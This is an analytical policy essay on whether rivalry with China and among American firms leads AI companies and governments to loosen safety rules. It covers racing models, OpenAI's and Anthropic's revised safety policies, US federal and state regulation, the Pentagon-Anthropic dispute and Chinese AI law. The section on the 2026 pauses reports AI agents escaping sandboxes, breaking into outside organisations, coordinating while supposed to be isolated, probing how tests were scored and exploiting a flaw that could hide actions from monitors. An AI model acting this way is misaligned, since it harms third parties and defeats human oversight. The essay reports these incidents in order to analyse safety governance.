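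The prize may also be smaller than the models assume. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. There may be no finish line either, only a long contest to stay ahead. If second place is worth having, enmity is lower and so is the risk. In the two-team case in the table above, where teams know each other's capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. A payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) implies that each team's expected payoff would also double, from 0.29 to 0.58, partly because losing hurts less. (A windfall clause is a company's promise to share extremely large profits.)

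But a race that continues after someone wins can also lead developers to take more risk. In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let safety depend on the loser's precautions as well, both sides became less careful, because each got only part of the benefit of its own caution. In their simplest case, with enmity at its maximum and both sides' precautions counting equally, safety falls by half. Their assumption seems closer to the actual situation, because Chinese developers usually match an American capability within a year, and the world then depends on the precautions of both.

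A more basic problem with treating each country as a single player is that companies also race against others in their own country. In the 2013 formula, D is the gap between the first team and the second, wherever they are based, and for a leading American company the second team is usually American too. A seven-month lead over China gives Anthropic little room for caution if OpenAI is a few weeks behind. American companies can use the national lead only if something makes them slow down together, such as a law or an agreement they all keep. Unless governments coordinate their own companies, the risk is therefore higher than a two-country model suggests. The US government could coordinate a slowdown without Beijing's consent, as long as the delay was no longer than the lead.

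The last assumption is that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if one side minds a disaster less, the race becomes more dangerous, because that side takes fewer precautions and the other side takes fewer in response. They suggest that autocracies may care less about casualties than democracies do, though they offer no evidence about AI. The risk is also higher if much of the harm falls on people outside the race, because the competitors don't take that harm into account.

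A developer has more reason to be careful if the harm from cutting corners falls mainly on itself. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which only the unsafe player bears the risk. Developers may still cut corners in such a race, since a careless player may also win. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results also hold when the harm falls mainly on the careless developer.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a game like this with 338 participants. Playing in pairs, they repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants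 facing the 90% maximum still often chose unsafe development, and did so no less often than those facing 60%.

The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. When they looked for other patterns, participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had just done so, with the odds more than 80% higher in the fullest versions of the analysis. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker, and was statistically significant in one of those versions but not in another. A game between strangers can't show how a company's board or a government would behave, but it supports the idea that people take risks because they see a rival doing so. If that carries over to AI, the belief that a rival has dropped its safeguards could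 do just as much damage when it is false.

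## Have American AI companies lowered their safeguards because of rivals?

Three leading American AI companies have loosened their written safety rules with rivals in mind: Google in February 2025, OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026. Only Google cited competition between countries. OpenAI and Anthropic referred to other developers without saying where those developers were based. In the second half of 2026, both companies also paused some of their training after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

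### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In its 2018 AI Principles, Google listed AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. In the new text, it promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which may rule out some of the same uses, but Google decides which ones.

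Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, another Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They cited a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", which points to China. The post appeared about a week after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors, which fits that explanation. But the timing also fits a domestic explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced defence partnerships in late 2024 and the pledge limited what Google could offer the same customers. A large customer can also press for looser rules directly, as the Pentagon later did in its dispute with Anthropic.

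### OpenAI's clause about other developers

OpenAI's safety framework covers models that could help cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. The first version, from December 2023, let OpenAI release a model only if the company rated its risk medium or lower with safeguards in place, whatever other developers did.

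OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

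The clause refers only to "another frontier AI model developer", which could be DeepSeek or Meta. It drew immediate criticism, and those who responded included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks (Fortune, 2025).

The reasoning behind the clause works better for some dangers than for others. Someone who can already get help with a weapon from a careless rival's model gains little from a second model. But a model that acts harmfully on its own adds to the danger regardless of what rivals have released. If two such models each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. Elsewhere, OpenAI's framework distinguishes malicious users from misbehaving models, but the clause covers both. If OpenAI strictly applies the condition about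 overall risk, that should stop it from using the clause for misbehaving models.

OpenAI may have changed its testing more than its rules. The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The new framework relies more on automated tests, checked by deeper investigations, because OpenAI was releasing better models "more often than ever". Shorter reviews count as erosion by the test set out earlier. Competition for customers would lead to faster releases, but OpenAI attributed them to technical progress.

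The same revision dropped persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the risks the framework tracks. OpenAI said the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that it would rely on its usage rules instead. It didn't cite rivals as a reason for this change.

### Anthropic's duty to pause

Anthropic's original policy was stricter. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stronger protections called ASL-3. If it couldn't do so immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It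 also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security protections were ready. Anthropic expected to need the harshest steps rarely.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". A duty to delay remains only in an appendix about competitors, and it applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic is ahead, it will delay such a model until the risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

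The opening of the earlier policy sounded absolute, but in a footnote Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Here is how the two versions apply to a highly capable model that Anthropic can't yet show to be safe.

| Situation | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
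| Anthropic has a significant lead | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Rivals are close, and strong evidence shows they are all careful | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Rivals are close, and nobody outside knows how careful they are | Pause until safeguards are ready | No clear duty to delay |
| A rival is close and dangerously careless | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards | No duty to delay |

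The biggest change is in the third row. The old policy required Anthropic to stop when it didn't know how careful its rivals were, but the new one lets it continue. This will probably be the usual situation, since Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell which scenario applies. The first row is close to the 2013 racing model, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

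According to its version history, Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not oblige it to do so. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still included the appendix on competitors.

Version 3.0 also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside expert review in some cases. Anthropic also promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 still erodes a company-level guardrail by the earlier test, because it shrinks the duty to stop, but that isn't evidence that any released model became less safe.

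Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had trouble telling when a model crosses a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that doesn't prove they would help someone make a weapon, and better models come out before laboratory trials finish. Second, it said Washington had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Third, a company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place without help from others.

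Unclear thresholds are a reason to redraw them, but they don't explain why a pause should depend on Anthropic's lead. That condition comes from what the policy calls a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone is left at a disadvantage while others carry on. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. The policy says that Anthropic had not yet had to pause while less careful developers pressed on, but considered this likely enough to prepare for.

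The risk that foreign states would steal models also made the old promise harder to keep. The 2025 policy required security against theft by state-level attackers for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. A company could therefore fail to meet the standard even if it were years ahead of every Chinese developer.

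Anthropic had loosened some rules earlier without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, models that can act on a computer by themselves. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the testing organisation METR, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, communicating on a message board although they were supposed to be isolated. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

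OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and OpenAI admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research".

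Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that the company's word "pacing" echoed a public letter safety experts had signed after the hack. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on products.

OpenAI also suspected that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in hacking. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra except where the work met new security requirements. This complied with the framework only if those requirements counted as adequate safeguards. In the post announcing them, OpenAI also said that the framework needed to change.

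The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.

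Outsiders can't fully confirm that the problem is solved. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

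OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that the company's safety requirements slow releases. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November, according to its list of safety announcements.

In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. By the end of August, the company had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

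On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the speed of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could help with the information problem in Anthropic's policy by telling one company how careful another is.

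The pauses show that competition doesn't always stop companies from slowing down for safety, but these were relatively easy cases. OpenAI's two pauses totalled 25 days, compared with an American lead over China of about seven months, and neither stopped all of its work. The dangers were also unusually visible. The agents attacked identifiable organisations, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Companies have commercial reasons to prevent harms this visible, so the pauses are weak evidence of how they would handle rarer dangers.

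### Does a careful company that falls behind protect anyone?

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that the danger depends on every developer, so one company's pause doesn't stop the others. If a careful company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies this as the company's main justification. Hassabis and Amodei have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

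Some critics answer that Anthropic had presented its promise as unconditional, and could have said from the start that the promise depended on others doing the same. The footnote in the old policy is a partial defence, but it covered only rivals who were already dangerously careless or about to be. A promise to stop is also most useful when stopping would hurt the company. If the company can drop the promise once rivals get close, employees and governments can't rely on it when they most need it.

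The argument can also be self-fulfilling. OpenAI and Anthropic can each point to the other, and each will be right that the other hasn't stopped. This is the outcome in the cooperation models described earlier, where firms race because each expects the others to.

Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic itself credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. So one company's strict rules can influence others without an agreement, and looser rules may spread the same way.

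Anthropic's argument is strongest for a long pause when competitors really are careless. A company that stopped for two years would probably lose the staff, money and computing power it needs to study the most advanced models. The argument is much weaker for a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and remained one of the leading developers. In September, OpenAI said it would slow or stop work on any system it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. Unlike the 2025 clause, this promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, though OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

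### Is the rival Chinese or American?

Anthropic's main competitors in February 2026 were probably American, because OpenAI and Google were much closer to it than any Chinese developer was. Under the new policy, Anthropic counts as leading only if it has clear evidence that no competitor from any country will soon have a highly capable model, so a lead over China alone isn't enough.

China could still have an indirect effect. Anthropic blames part of its change on a political climate that puts competitiveness ahead of safety, and American politicians often justify that priority by pointing to China. If fear of China prevents a law that would bind every American company, competition among those companies could still push them to lower their safeguards, even if none does so because of a Chinese model.

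The timing of any weakening in safeguards could help show whether Chinese or domestic competition is the main cause. If it is Chinese competition, safeguards should weaken after strong Chinese releases. If it is domestic competition, they should weaken after American launches or when a company needs to impress investors before raising money. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, yet OpenAI paused training within weeks. This is slight evidence against China as the main pressure, but the Hugging Face break-in could have forced a pause even if Chinese pressure was strong.

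Researchers could also compare how much American companies loosen their rules in different markets. Chinese companies can hardly compete for American military contracts, so if American companies loosen their rules for those contracts as much as for other work, fear of losing these customers to Chinese rivals can't be the reason. A company might still loosen its rules to help the United States stay ahead of China, as Google suggested in 2025. To tell whether that motive is sincere, outsiders would need records of what executives discussed before the decision.

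Anthropic's risk reports may eventually show which rivals the company was worried about, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, unless it redacts that part. If Anthropic judges that the industry's AI systems pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals' models make its own contribution to that risk small, the report must compare its safeguards with those of relevant competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision.

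Agreements between American companies would most directly test which rivals they are worried about. A company that mainly fears China should welcome a common slowdown at home, as long as it is shorter than the American lead, while one that mainly wants to beat its domestic competitors has more reason to avoid a slowdown, especially if it expects to overtake them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating pauses "across labs and across countries". On 29 November OpenAI went further and proposed that all developers show that their safeguards work before moving past agreed levels of capability, starting with whether people can monitor what a system does. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would check whether a company can spot risky behaviour.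 Without such checks, a company could publicly support the proposal and still keep racing.

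## How has rivalry with China changed American government rules, civilian and military?

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has revoked the main federal safety rule for frontier models, fought state AI laws and pressed AI companies to lift their limits on military use. Officials often cited competition with China as a reason for the civilian changes. No federal law yet requires a company to test a frontier model before releasing it. But several states have passed AI laws, and in November 2026 Trump said he could accept guardrails that didn't put the United States far behind China.

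### From a reporting duty to a voluntary review

In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance". The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, quotes this line at the start of its AI strategy.

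The timing suggests that Trump revoked Biden's order for domestic political reasons, even though the word "dominance" implies a rival. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 election platform. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order, and American investors became alarmed only a week later, so the revocation can't have been a response to that shock.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, was more openly about China. Trump signed three orders alongside it, which Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* summarises. One was meant to speed up building data centres and another to promote exports of American AI, both of which would help in a contest with China. The third added a requirement that federal agencies buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality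 first. It had more to do with American arguments about bias than with China.

In December 2025, Trump issued an order urging Congress to pass a federal law overriding state AI laws. Republicans argue that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China, according to Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*. Because a president can't repeal state laws himself, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, as Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. He also told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

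The campaign has had little success. The Senate had already rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1. By June 2026 the administration's own effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Also in June, Trump's order on voluntary reviews of AI models before release restored part of what he had abolished. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, has a central role in the reviews. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* links the change to alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model released in April. Competition with China hadn't eased, so a government can restore a safeguard during such competition if a new capability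 is alarming enough.

But several developers had already agreed in May to give CAISI early access to their models, according to the accounting firm EY, so the order mostly formalised something companies were willing to do.

### How companies use the China argument

Companies have used competition with China to argue both for and against rules. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI pointed to DeepSeek's progress and asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic's submission also cited China, but asked for tighter chip controls and government testing of models for national security risks. OpenAI's proposal would have saved it money whatever China did. The tests Anthropic requested would have applied to its own models, though chip controls would have held back its Chinese competitors.

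By May 2026 large technology firms were lobbying harder for a single national AI standard. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that differing state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. Complying with different state laws does cost companies money, but a company that sells in all 50 states would want a single standard even if it had no Chinese competitors, so the argument about China mostly makes the request sound more urgent.

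### Trump's change of tone

In September 2026 Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference, and called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". In November, after his party had lost both chambers of Congress, he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails". He said he would work with Democrats on them but didn't want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position", according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

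When asked whether beating China justified the risks, Trump said that China would build the technology anyway. He also claimed that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. That is false, because China regulates its AI developers, but the belief could still weaken American rules. In the racing models described earlier, a leader has less reason to hold back if it thinks its rival is careless.

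Arab 48 (2026) reported that Trump put China about a year behind the United States in AI. That is a larger gap than Epoch AI estimates, and it undercuts his warning, because a country with a year's lead could require a month of testing for each model and still be well ahead.

He also said that the Justice Department was already managing the risk, and that officials had warned the head of one large AI company to prepare for prison. He didn't name the man or the company, and nobody has confirmed the story, according to SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“*. If it is true, the threat changed one company's behaviour, but other companies can't learn from it what is forbidden.

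### Which rules can a government enforce?

The White House Accord, signed by six companies in September 2026, has no stated penalty for companies that break it. Some states have gone further by passing laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the largest frontier developers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, the same month as Trump's order against state AI laws. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that these two states, along with Colorado, Texas and Illinois, will keep setting the standard companies have to meet.

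Congress has several bills to choose from. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. He and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would freeze state laws on how developers build AI, and it would impose federal duties in exchange.

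| Measure | What a frontier developer has to do | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Offer its most powerful models for review before release | No |
| White House Accord | Keep internal monitors, commission outside assessments, set up a board committee | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
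| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state | Yes, from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Report incidents, undergo independent audits, obey emergency orders to suspend a model | Only if Congress passes it |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Publish a safety plan and undergo an independent audit every six months | Only if Congress passes it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |

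Federal law therefore still doesn't require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, allow an audit or report a serious incident. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five companies to voluntarily report incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The US government also can't use its new incident channel with China to share incidents that companies don't report to it.

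In one exit poll from the November midterm elections, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which makes a federal override of state laws much less likely. New safety laws will also be hard to pass, since Trump can veto them until January 2029 and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Bipartisan bills like the FRONTIER Act have the best chance. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that in September two leading Republican senators, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were already working on a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

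### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most new types before development and again before fielding.

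The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. It is also internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made such rules easier to set aside. His AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. This power appears to cover the directive's tests and approvals. The board could exempt a weapon from them without amending the directive, so the lack of an amendment would be poor evidence that the limits still hold.

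The strategy also requires "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services, Defense One (2026) reported. Under that clause, a supplier can't forbid any use that the law allows. The strategy justifies its changes by citing the need for military "dominance" and speed, so the race is at least part of the official reason here.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

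The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons. The company believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also thought Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake could cause.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to the local radio station WFMD. In public, then, the Pentagon and Anthropic mainly disagreed about who should have the power to rule these uses out. This matters in practice because "all lawful uses" could include something that Anthropic's terms forbade, since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that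 pass its reviews.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He also said many other vendors had never raised such concerns. An American company that keeps a restriction can lose a military contract to an American competitor that doesn't, whatever Chinese developers are doing.

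Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March the Pentagon issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand. The law at issue in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also noted that the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon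 official told Amodei in an email about a contract that they were "very close".

A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but its motives didn't matter under this law.

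The courts considered partly different risks. Lin found that Anthropic can't see, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The appeals court worried that Anthropic could build restrictions into the next version before delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, which makes hidden restrictions less likely, though no test can cover every situation.

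For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, while other agencies are free to use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

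Competition with China is a poor explanation for the ban. When Trump and Hegseth announced it, they complained that a company was trying to dictate to the military, and neither mentioned China. A government afraid of losing its lead would also have had good reason to keep a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". Within weeks, other officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos. The "any lawful use" rule is more clearly linked to that competition, and it weakens guardrails more widely because it applies to every company that sells AI to the Pentagon.

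### The Iran war

The dispute reached a crisis point just before the American war with Iran, and the war affected how the courts handled it. On 8 April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It gave more weight to the Pentagon's control over its AI suppliers "during an active military conflict" than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

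The litigation reveals much less about how the military used AI in the fighting. The Pentagon has used Claude in connection with "various military operations" since 2024, according to the order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and the phase-out period allowed it to keep using Claude after the war began. Pentagon officials also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Lin describes the incident without naming the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. None of this shows whether the military used Claude to choose targets in Iran.

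### Do rules cost the United States its lead?

American companies' lead over China apparently did not grow after Trump revoked Biden's order, as it should have if federal safety rules had been holding them back. Epoch AI estimates that the lead averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, a period that includes the 15 months when Biden's order was in force, and that it was still six to seven months in autumn 2026. This is only weak evidence that the rules weren't slowing companies down, because the order mostly required paperwork, and chip controls and distillation also affect the gap.

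California's SB 53 is a second test. It has applied to the largest developers since January 2026, and American companies still released enough strong models that year to push Kimi K3 well down the rankings within two months. They might have released models faster without the law, but nobody has shown that it delayed one.

Supporters of the claim can point to the delays that safety work causes. OpenAI says its security measures after the Hugging Face break-in delayed its research, and a law requiring similar measures would presumably delay other companies too. How much the lead would shrink depends on the rule. If every American model had to wait 30 days for a government review, the lead, measured by release dates, would shrink from seven months to six. It wouldn't shrink by another month with each new model, because developers could work on the next one during the review. The audits in the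 Great American AI Act would shrink the lead less, since developers could keep working and releasing models during the audits.

Limits on data centres are probably a bigger threat to America's lead over China than safety tests, because computing power is its largest advantage. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures in November to restrict data centres. Trump told CBS that China doesn't face the same obstacles in building them. But people who oppose a data centre near their homes are mostly worried about electricity and water, so weaker safety rules for AI models wouldn't win them over.

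The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would impose a compulsory pause on advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public. If that took more than seven months and Chinese developers kept going, the United States could lose its whole lead.

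## Do Chinese developers and regulators accept weaker safeguards?

Chinese law puts more duties on AI companies than American federal law does, so Trump's claim that "China has no guardrails" is wrong. But most of those duties concern what a chatbot tells the public and do little to stop a model from helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. Chinese models have usually been easier to misuse than American ones in US government tests. In autumn 2026, several Chinese developers began publishing more safety results and reducing their models' hacking abilities, partly because Beijing was planning new restrictions.

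### What the law requires before a launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal company use. If a service could influence public opinion, as any general chatbot could, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

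A 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The last condition prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse anything remotely sensitive.

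Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, followed in July 2026. An earlier draft required providers to watch for emotional dependence and to have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide.

According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. The rules don't require developers to assess risks based on what their models can do. However, China requires more incident reporting than the United States does. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the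 public.

| Duty on an AI developer | Chinese national rules | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Test a public chatbot for banned content before launch | Yes | No |
| Report serious security incidents to the government | Yes | No general duty |
| Test a model for help with weapons or cyberattacks, or for loss of control | No | No |
| Publish the results of safety tests | No | No |

On the last two rows, neither national government requires much, and California's SB 53 goes further than both.

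### Censorship is a different safeguard

Developers can use the same methods, refusal training and filters, to stop a model from criticising the Communist Party and to stop it from helping with a weapon. But a model can do well at one and badly at the other. In an evaluation published in September 2025, CAISI found that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models did, and were much easier to talk into helping with malicious requests. A company with a small safety team will probably work first on the content that could make it lose its registration.

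Beijing could still use its system for policing political content against other dangers. It already has a register of public chatbots, a testing procedure and the power to stop a service. It could extend the tests to cover weapons and cyberattacks without passing a new law, whereas Washington could not require such tests under a voluntary accord.

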